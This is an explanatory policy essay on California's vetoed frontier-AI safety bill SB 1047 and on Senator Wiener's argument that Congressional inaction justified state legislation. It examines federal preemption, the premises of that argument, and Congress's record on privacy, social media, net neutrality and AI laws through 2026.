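# Congressional inaction as an argument for California's SB 1047

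## What was SB 1047, and how do state and federal law share the field?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures from the developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive general-purpose AI models of their time. Its supporters feared that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

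Much of the dispute was over whether a state or the federal government should write such rules. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made the inaction argument, that California had to act because Congress had not and was unlikely to in time. Several members of Congress, along with AI companies and trade groups, made what may be called the deference argument, that the matter belonged to Congress, which was working on it, and that California should hold back.

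The main politicians in the dispute were all California Democrats. Wiener has represented San Francisco in the State Senate since 2016. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, represented the same city in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, of San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo held neighbouring Silicon Valley seats, Eshoo until she retired in January 2025. All four members of Congress opposed the bill, and Newsom, governor since 2019, had the power to sign or veto it. In November 2026 San Francisco elected Wiener to the seat that Pelosi gives up in January 2027 (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). California also elected a new governor, Xavier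 Becerra (Kuang, 2026, *It's official*).

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The price test mattered because computing gets cheaper. When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. Once a dollar buys more than that, the same run costs less than $100 million and falls outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the dollar threshold would only have been adjusted for inflation.

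When Wiener introduced the bill, no existing model was that large. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, described a model at the threshold as substantially more powerful than any system then in existence. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and most start-ups would never have come near either figure.

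The duties depended on the bill's definition of a critical harm. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

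Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Yearly outside audits were to start in 2026. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who took concerns to the authorities.

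"Reasonable care" comes from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which explained Wiener's last round of changes, defined it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. The final text listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of firms with similar models. None of these was conclusive. A developer that tested thoroughly might have escaped liability even if a disaster occurred, while one that did much less than its rivals would have found it harder to defend itself.

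The shutdown duty covered only models and copies under the developer's own control. Critics attacked it as a "kill switch" that would end the open release of models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that developers who released a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

Under the bill's final text, the attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Even without such harm or threat, the attorney general could ask a court for an order against any violation.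 KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* overstated the August changes when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's later regulations and guidance.

Two provisions bear directly on the argument about Congress. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and from its US AI Safety Institute, and it required California's own guidance to be consistent with theirs. The state would therefore have relied on federal technical work while adding the legal force that the federal guidance lacked. Section 22609 provided that the new rules would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted (displaced) them. This clause changed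 little, since federal law prevails over state law in any case, but it made explicit that Congress could overrule California later.

### From outline to veto

A California bill must pass committees and a floor vote in the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. SB 1047 moved through this process as follows.

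- September 2023: Wiener published a detailed outline.
- 7 February 2024: he introduced the bill.
- 21 May 2024: the Senate passed it, 32–1.
- August 2024: Wiener amended it in the Assembly. He adopted the reasonable-care standard, dropped a planned enforcement agency called the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to publish their protocols.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passed the amended bill, 48–16.
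- 29 August 2024: the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 9 September 2024: the bill went to Newsom, who had until the end of the month to decide.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed it.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the dates of the first votes, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists those of the last steps. Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 on the day of the vote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Assembly members may add or change votes after the roll call, which probably explains the difference.

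Lofgren complained in August that the bill was moving quickly, which it was by the standards of Congress. Wiener answered that it had been public in outline for nearly a year and had by then passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and one floor vote.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and took no account of how people used them. The legislature did not override the veto, and KTVU noted in *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* that overrides rarely happen in California. An override would have required two thirds of each house. That meant 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024), where the bill had just won 30, and 54 in the Assembly, where it had won 48.

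A federal bill must likewise pass two chambers in identical words, and the president can veto it. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to close debate, so a bare majority is seldom enough. In 2024 Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so any AI law needed support from both parties. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end must be reintroduced in the next one. The 118th Congress, which was sitting while California debated SB 1047, ended in January 2025.

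Congress often combines many proposals on a subject into one large bill, whereas the California legislature usually takes up each proposal separately. Wiener reminded Lofgren of this difference in response to her complaint that SB 1047 neglected present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. The California legislature had begun that session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending in August, including several on those subjects.

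### Who may legislate

A state does not need permission from Congress to make law. States have what courts call the police power, a general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their people. The federal government has no such general power, so Congress must base each statute on a power that the Constitution grants it. For business regulation, this is usually the power over commerce among the states. The Constitution also places some direct limits on the states. For example, a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses to favour its own.

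When valid federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts have used the clause to develop the doctrine of preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into two kinds. Express preemption rests on explicit words in a federal statute or regulation. For example, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating airline rates, routes or services, so a state that tried to cap fares today would lose in court.

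Federal law can also preempt state law without saying so, which is called implied preemption. A court may find that federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. It may also find that the state and federal laws conflict, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In areas that states have traditionally governed, the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law. It has applied this presumption inconsistently, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a federal AI statute that did not mention state law could lead to years of litigation over which state laws survived. Congress can lower that risk with a savings clause, which a guide from Duke University (2022) defines as a provision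 that limits a statute's preemptive effect by specifying which state laws it leaves in place.

When Congress displaces state rules, it usually replaces them with its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found this pattern across a century of new technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field without a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. This is one reason a moratorium, a federal ban on state AI laws for a set number of years, is unusual.

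### Floors, ceilings and the patchwork

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. A floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter. For example, federal law set the minimum wage at $7.25 an hour in 2009, and in 2024 California required most employers to pay at least $16. A ceiling forbids states to go further than the federal standard. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labelling rules of this kind and replaced them with a far weaker national standard, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.

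Congress has also adopted arrangements in between. Its rules on nutrition labels let states enforce the national standard but not change it. In 1967, Congress overrode state standards for car exhaust but allowed California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver to keep stricter rules. Carmakers found that they could tolerate two standards, but not more.

Critics of state regulation use the word "patchwork" to mean many differing state laws that bind the same company. Food manufacturers faced this prospect in the late 1980s, when numerous states were considering their own labelling bills, and the industry asked Congress for a single rule. The complaint is much stronger when two states demand contradictory labels, since no one package can satisfy both, than when one state merely demands more than the other. In the latter case, a company can meet the stricter rule everywhere and sell the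 same product nationwide, though doing so costs money.

These distinctions matter for SB 1047 because "leave it to Congress" can mean different things. If California had enacted the bill and Congress had later set a floor for frontier models, the state's stricter duties would have stood, but a ceiling would have preempted any state duties that exceeded it. In 2024 there was neither, since no federal statute set safety duties for the developers of such models. As late as April 2026, Congress had enacted no law granting broad authority to regulate AI, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reposted as *From CRS* (2026). Section 22609 therefore had no federal AI statute to yield to, and no act of Congress required the delay that some people asked of California.

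## What exactly did Senator Wiener argue about Congress?

Wiener argued that Congress's inaction gave California a reason to use a power it already had. He never suggested that the state needed permission from Congress. He repeated this argument from February to September 2024, but his wording and confidence varied, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

### His statements in order

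On 8 February, the day after Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office said California had an "indispensable role" in AI safety because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt. That order, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the federal government. A later president could revoke it with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

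Wiener was milder in interviews that month. He told KQED that he would "love to have one unified, federal law" on AI safety, but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. He told Semafor that he did not have "enormous confidence" that Congress would act. The federal government had failed on data privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), he said, "so we stepped in". He would not call federal AI policy a complete failure, because Biden had worked hard on safety standards, but he thought only a statute could make such standards reliably binding. He also rejected the suggestion that California would become the de facto federal regulator. He said the state would be protecting its own residents, though he hoped other states and eventually the federal government would follow.

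In March, Wiener also argued for dealing with the harms of AI before it was too late, which lawmakers had failed to do with social media (Eric He, 2024, *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*).

Wiener's argument about Congress appears inconsistently in the official record. Committee staff in the California legislature write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, usually with a statement from the bill's author. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) included a statement that closely followed the February press release, but instead of describing Congress as paralysed, Wiener expressed doubt about the "political prospects for joint action between the White House and Congress". His statement in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of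 18 June did not mention Congress.

At the hearing, Wiener described Congress as "fairly paralyzed around tech policy" and said that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked whether Congress was working on anything similar to SB 1047, Wiener replied that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had said a week earlier that he saw nothing significant on AI moving. Wiener agreed that a uniform federal law was "the ideal approach" and said Congress could displace California's law if it passed a reasonable one. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice-chair, was undecided on the bill but also doubted that Congress would act, saying he did not know whether it would ever address the subject.

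Wiener gave his fullest account on 5 August in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview with the law professor Kevin Frazier for the legal publication Lawfare. He said Congress had not acted because the technology industry had "incapacitated" it, though he did not think it was idle in general and praised its recent laws on infrastructure and climate. Frazier asked what progress in Washington would make him pause, and mentioned three AI bills that OpenAI had endorsed. Wiener did not name anything that would. He said the bills might not pass, and that Congress could always preempt California in "a year or two years or five years". He also warned that federal policy might go backwards, since the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order.

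Six days later he wrote to Lofgren. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* devotes only two paragraphs to the role of the states, but they include his best-known line on the subject. Apart from the TikTok ban, he wrote, Congress "has not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks". It had not passed laws to address data privacy, address the harms of social media beyond TikTok, or establish net neutrality, while California had repeatedly legislated on all three. Given how fast AI was advancing and how serious the consequences could be, he concluded, "we have a duty to use our authority to safeguard the public".

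Wiener repeated the line to the press that month with one word changed, saying that Congress had passed no major technology "regulation" since the days of floppy disks, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. This claim is narrower than the one in his letter to Lofgren. For example, a law that pays companies to build chip factories would be a counterexample to the letter but hardly to the press statement.

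By 26 August, Wiener was referring to "the void left by Congressional inaction" in Fortune (2024). After the veto, he said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he again pointed to Congress's "continuing paralysis".

### The argument as a set of premises

Wiener was making a political case and never set it out formally. Put together from these statements, it runs roughly as follows.

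1. The most capable AI models will soon pose a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. A single federal law would be the best response.
3. Congress will not pass an adequate law in time.
4. California can reduce the risk with a law of its own.
5. Passing such a law now would do less harm than waiting for Congress.

Therefore, California should legislate now.

Wiener's conclusion does not depend on his preference for a federal law. That preference was a concession that let him appeal to people who thought AI was a national issue. It also committed him to accepting preemption by a "reasonable" federal law, though the word "reasonable" left him free to oppose a weak one.

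Wiener's premise that Congress would not act "in time" depended on how soon dangerous AI models would arrive. If they were a year away, Congress only had to be slow for him to be right, but if they were 15 years away, at least seven more Congresses would have a chance to act, and he would have needed much stronger grounds for expecting all of them to fail.

However, if waiting is dangerous and acting has few drawbacks, the argument requires only a substantial chance that Congress will fail, not certainty. Wiener's remark to Semafor about lacking "enormous confidence" would therefore have supported the argument almost as well as the floppy-disk line, and it is much harder to refute.

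### Which premises he defended

Most of Wiener's evidence supported his claim about risk. He cited reporting that advanced models were nearly good enough at helping to build biological weapons to be dangerous, and he quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models.

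This evidence is better on how bad the harm could be than on when it might come. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly committee that current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might. Wiener had explained why to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations in training, and tests of existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. The bill's threshold was ten times higher, and nobody could rule out such capabilities in models above it without testing them. That is a sensible case for precaution, but it does not establish that the danger would arrive before Congress could act.

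Wiener based his forecast about Congress mainly on its record. Scalise's remark was better evidence, because it concerned AI in particular and came from the person who largely decides which bills reach the House floor. Applying the older record to AI requires assuming that AI safety resembles privacy and net neutrality more than it resembles TikTok. The TikTok law, Wiener's own exception, complicates his argument because Congress passed it on national security grounds, and he told Lofgren that SB 1047 addressed "severe and very tangible risks to national security". The same concern might have moved Congress to act on frontier models too. His theory about industry influence offers a partial answer, since the leading AI developers were American companies with far more allies in Washington than TikTok's Chinese owner had.

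Wiener argued that California could reach AI developers, but he mostly assumed that it could regulate them competently. The bill's duties applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it trained its models, so a developer could avoid them only by not doing business in what he called the fifth largest economy in the world. Several of the main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also had their headquarters in the Bay Area. Irwin, who had worked on cybersecurity, asked whether the state could hire people with the necessary expertise. Wiener conceded that hiring experts was a problem throughout government and said the state would have to pay enough to attract them.

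Irwin also asked Wiener what harm there was in waiting. He cited privacy and social media, where lawmakers had held back until the damage was done. He also argued that the bill would add little burden for developers. The large developers had already promised to test their models for safety, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The bill required no licence and did not impose strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

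Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that testing took weeks and cost between several hundred thousand dollars and a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a $3 million test would add 3 percent. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage development by making developers liable for what other people did with their models. Painter's figures do not measure that effect.

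If the companies were going to test their models anyway, as they had promised, the law would burden them little but also add little safety. Wiener replied that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. This is a good reason to make the promises binding, and it suggests that most of the bill's benefit would have come later, when some company was tempted to break its promise.

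Wiener was less convincing when he offered the reassurance that Congress could preempt the law later. A Congress too paralysed to pass an AI safety law would probably also be too paralysed to override a bad one from California. If he was right that Congress would not act, the state legislature would probably have had to correct any mistakes itself.

### A prediction, a duty and a precedent

Within a few sentences of the letter to Lofgren, Wiener claimed that Congress had failed to act, that California had acted instead, and that California now had a duty to act. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

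Wiener predicted that Congress would not pass an AI safety law in time because it had so rarely regulated technology before. He only implied this in the letter but said it more openly to Semafor and Frazier. A bill on frontier models with support from leaders in both chambers and a realistic path to 60 Senate votes would have been strong evidence against his prediction. So would evidence that AI legislation didn't face the obstacles that stopped privacy legislation. A long list of introduced bills would have been weak evidence, as Wiener rightly told Frazier.

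The claim of duty depends much less on forecasts. If a state owes its residents protection from a serious danger, that duty lasts until a federal law takes effect. Even if Congress is likely to act in three years, residents are exposed in the meantime. To rebut this claim, a critic would have to show that the danger was not the state's to manage, that the proposed law would not protect anyone, or that existing law already did enough.

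Some of Wiener's own statements support such a critic. In his conversation with Frazier, he accepted that federal law might preempt parts of the bill that touched on national security. He also told the Assembly committee that people could already sue the developer of a harmful model under ordinary tort law, and that this liability was much broader than anything in SB 1047. The "void" therefore contained some law, but no statute required developers to test a model and guard against catastrophe before anyone had been hurt.

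California had filled gaps like this before. In 2018 it passed a net neutrality law that Wiener wrote and a data privacy law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, described states as filling a "perceived vacuum" left by Congress, and counted more than a dozen that had passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018.

The fact that states often pass such laws doesn't show that the laws work. Evidence that the earlier laws had done little for residents, or that their costs had exceeded their benefits, would weaken the precedent even if Congress never passed another technology law. Wiener's main evidence was that companies had not left California after the privacy law, although its opponents had predicted they would. This shows that one feared harm did not occur, but not that the law succeeded. Privacy is also an odd model for a bill meant to prevent harm. At the June hearing, Wiener had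 called it a "complete disaster" because nobody had acted until the harm was done.

### From acting to SB 1047

Even if all five premises are true, they support passing some California law against catastrophic risk, but not SB 1047 in particular. A licensing system, or a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans, would also have filled the gap that Congress left. Wiener told the Assembly committee that he had turned down requests for licensing and strict liability. He had reasons for preferring his own approach, but congressional inaction was not one of them, because it supported the alternatives equally.

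The spring version of the bill required developers to certify their safety findings to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The August amendments removed both the perjury penalty and the division. Wiener's argument about Congress hardly changed over those months, and it applied equally well to both versions.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the argument took the place of a defence of specific requirements. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had objected that the certification requirements were "hopelessly unworkable". The committee followed this objection with Wiener's statement of why the provisions were needed, which opened with the poor prospects for joint action in Washington. But Congress's failure to act does not make the requirements workable.

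Newsom accepted much of the case for state action but vetoed the bill over its focus on models' size and cost, an objection that had nothing to do with Congress. In his response, Wiener said he was "glad to see the Governor agree" that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them.

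## Had Congress really failed to regulate technology?

Wiener based his forecast about Congress on its record, but his best-known summary of that record, the floppy-disk line, is wrong if taken literally. Congress had passed many technology laws since the 1990s, and several of them bound technology companies. But it had passed no general law on data privacy, social media, net neutrality or AI when Wiener wrote to Lofgren in August 2024, and it still had not by November 2026.

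### Three readings of the floppy-disk line

The phrase gives no exact date. Apple's first iMac, released in August 1998, had no floppy drive, but Sony sold the disks until 2011. Wiener had told the Assembly committee that Congress had passed nothing significant since the 1990s, so that is the fairest cutoff for judging his claim. Congress passed two of the most important internet laws in October 1998, so they do not contradict him, but the table includes them as examples of binding federal law on technology.

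| Year | Statute | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Websites must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13 |
| 1998 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | Bans breaking copy protection; shields websites from liability for users' copyright infringement if they remove the material on notice |
| 2003 | CAN-SPAM Act | Commercial email must not mislead, and senders must honour opt-out requests within 10 business days |
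| 2018 | FOSTA-SESTA | Removes websites' legal immunity in some sex-trafficking cases; makes it a crime to run a site in order to promote prostitution |
| 2021 | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Coordinates federal AI research; orders voluntary guidance on risk |
| 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | Funds chip factories and research |
| 2022 | INFORM Consumers Act | Online marketplaces must verify the identity of high-volume sellers |
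| April 2024 | Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the TikTok law) | App stores and hosting companies must drop TikTok unless its Chinese owner sells it |
| April 2024 | Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act | Data brokers may not transfer Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control |
| May 2024 | REPORT Act | Platforms must report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children |
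| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request |

Wiener made an exception for TikTok and referred only to "major" laws, so he almost certainly did not mean that Congress had passed no technology statute at all. The laws in the table would disprove that claim. The CHIPS and Science Act alone provided about $53 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research.

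Recent federal statutes also bound technology companies. CAN-SPAM covers nearly every business that sends commercial email. FOSTA-SESTA narrowed Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the final Senate vote. President Biden signed the REPORT Act only three months before Wiener's letter. The oddest omission is the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, because Congress enacted it in the same package as the TikTok law, which Wiener mentioned. The House had earlier passed the data act on its own by 414 to 0.

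The word "major" makes Wiener's claim somewhat easier to defend. Each of these laws deals with one kind of message, crime, seller or foreign buyer, so a person could reasonably call them all minor. But on that reading the claim is a judgement of importance, which a list of statutes can neither confirm nor refute.

Wiener's claim holds up if it means that Congress had passed no general statute on the subjects he cared about, such as a law setting duties for a whole industry on the handling of personal data. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he listed those subjects straight after the floppy-disk line. He also told Lofgren that he admired her work on them "in the face of massive institutional headwinds". He accepted that some members of Congress were trying, but complained that Congress had not finished the job.

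This record supports his forecast fairly well. In most of the laws it passed after the 1990s, Congress spent money, acted against foreign powers or dealt with crimes that almost nobody defends. SB 1047 would have put new duties on leading American companies before any disaster had happened, which Congress had seldom done to the technology industry.

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of an annual defence bill, the INFORM Consumers Act as part of a year-end spending bill, and the TikTok law together with military aid for Ukraine and Israel. A proposal that cannot pass alone may still become law inside a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, sometimes with little warning. Judging Congress by the fate of separate bills therefore somewhat underestimates its ability to legislate.

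### Privacy

In August 2024, the United States had no general privacy statute, only federal laws protecting particular kinds of data. A 1996 statute covers health records held by doctors and insurers, a 1999 statute covers customer data at financial companies, and COPPA covers young children's data online. A fitness app with no connection to a doctor or insurer mostly falls outside the health privacy law, even if it collects much the same information.

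The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that dates from 1938, and in 2019 it obtained a $5 billion settlement from Facebook over claims that the company had misled users about their control of their data. The ban works best against a company that breaks its promises and is much harder to use against one that makes few promises and keeps them.

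The April 2024 law on foreign adversaries is a narrow privacy statute. It bars a data broker from selling a list of Americans' precise locations to a company under Chinese control, but not from selling the same list to an American advertiser. Wiener's statement that Congress "has not passed data privacy legislation" is therefore accurate only if "general" is added, but his complaint was sound.

Congress still had not passed a general privacy law by June 2026, and Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* described a federal privacy standard as "long-elusive". Bipartisan bills had failed in 2022 and 2024, partly over whether they should displace state laws. That June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would let people delete their data, correct it and opt out of its sale. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions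 raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), 22 states by then had their own privacy laws, and the bill would preempt all state laws related to its provisions. Democrats objected that it would weaken protections in the stricter states, and even some Republicans questioned whether people who click "yes" without reading have really consented.

### Social media

Congress came closer to a general law on social media, at least for children. As of August 2024, federal law put some specific duties on social media companies but no general duty to protect users. The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, would have required platforms to design their services with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it, together with an update of COPPA, by 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, twelve days before Wiener's letter.

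A critic could have cited that vote as proof that Congress was moving to regulate technology. A House committee approved an altered version of the bill in September, but the full House never voted on it, and the bill expired when the 118th Congress ended.

In the next Congress, the House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which its Energy and Commerce Committee had combined from 12 proposals. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs, but would not impose KOSA's duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that it passed on 29 June 2026 by 267 to 117. That was 11 votes more than the required two thirds of those voting. To get Democratic support, the committee's leaders had changed the bill to let states enforce stricter laws.

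On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA, though Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee advanced four child-safety bills that day, some of which dealt with AI chatbots.

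By mid-November senators were putting their hopes in the annual defence bill. According to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, they had attached a narrower proposal that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms.

More than two years after the 91–3 vote, each chamber had passed a broad bill to protect children online, but in different Congresses and with different wording. This is a strong example for Wiener, because children's safety had overwhelming support in both parties and there was still no general law. But "paralysis" describes the cause poorly. The chambers disagreed about how strict the law should be, and civil liberties groups argued that both approaches threatened free speech. Such disagreements can end in compromise, as the House's own dispute over state laws did in June.

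### Net neutrality

The federal government had acted on net neutrality several times, but without a new statute its rules kept changing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015 under a Democratic majority. It repealed them in 2017 under a Republican majority, and a new Democratic majority voted to restore them in April 2024. Each decision depended on whether internet access counted as a "telecommunications service" under a 1996 act, because the FCC can regulate such services more heavily.

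Congress could have settled the matter but did not. The Senate voted 52–47 in 2018 to reverse the repeal of net neutrality rules, and the House passed a net neutrality bill 232–190 in 2019, but neither chamber took up the other's measure.

In the meantime, California enacted Wiener's SB 822 in September 2018. The law bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic for customers in the state and from charging websites for priority. The Justice Department sued the day the governor signed it but dropped the case in 2021, after Biden took office. Industry groups sued separately, and in January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to block the law.

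When Wiener wrote to Lofgren, the FCC's restored rules were not in force because another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had suspended them ten days earlier. The court struck them down in January 2025, holding that internet access is an "information service" under the 1996 act and that the FCC therefore had no power to impose the rules. It relied on a June 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

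That ruling made Wiener's point about Congress stronger than it had been in 2024. Before the ruling, a change of president could bring back federal net neutrality. Now a new FCC majority would probably need an act of Congress, and until then customers must rely on state laws such as SB 822. The history also supports his remark to Semafor that only a statute could make federal AI standards reliably binding.

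### AI and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress had passed laws on AI before August 2024, mostly to support research and to guide the government's own use of the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the National AI Initiative Act as arguably the most expansive of these laws. The act set up a White House office to coordinate research and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but it did not require developers to test their models.

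The main counterexample since then is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* calls it the first federal statute to target AI-generated content specifically. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries" such as AI deepfakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

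Platforms have separate duties, which took effect a year later. A website or app that mainly hosts users' content must give people a way to report these images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies. The Justice Department enforces the criminal part, and the FTC enforces the platforms' duties.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, adds that victims can sue for damages under the act. This appears to be a mistake. A separate bill, S 1837, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, as Mollenkamp reported.

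The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress could quickly pass a binding law on an AI harm, so Wiener's talk of paralysis was wrong if it meant that no binding AI law could pass. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, while the California Assembly was considering SB 1047. The House passed the Act 409 to 2, and it became law 11 months after it was introduced.

However, the act is weaker evidence about frontier models. A developer could comply fully without ever checking whether its model would help someone build a weapon. Large technology companies, including Meta and Snap, had also endorsed the bill. Wiener thought Congress had failed to act because the industry had incapacitated it, and a law the industry supported does not test that theory. A better test would be a law that burdened the leading AI developers against their wishes.

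Congress passed other technology laws in 2025, including the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Because the act places substantial duties on a new industry, it is probably a better counterexample to the floppy-disk line than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, if financial technology counts. Its main supporters included the companies it regulates, which wanted clear federal rules.

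The defence act of December 2025 contains 37 AI-related sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. For example, it requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems perform. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* described its safeguards as "very limited guardrails". They apply to the government's use of AI, so they do little to fill the gap that SB 1047 addressed.

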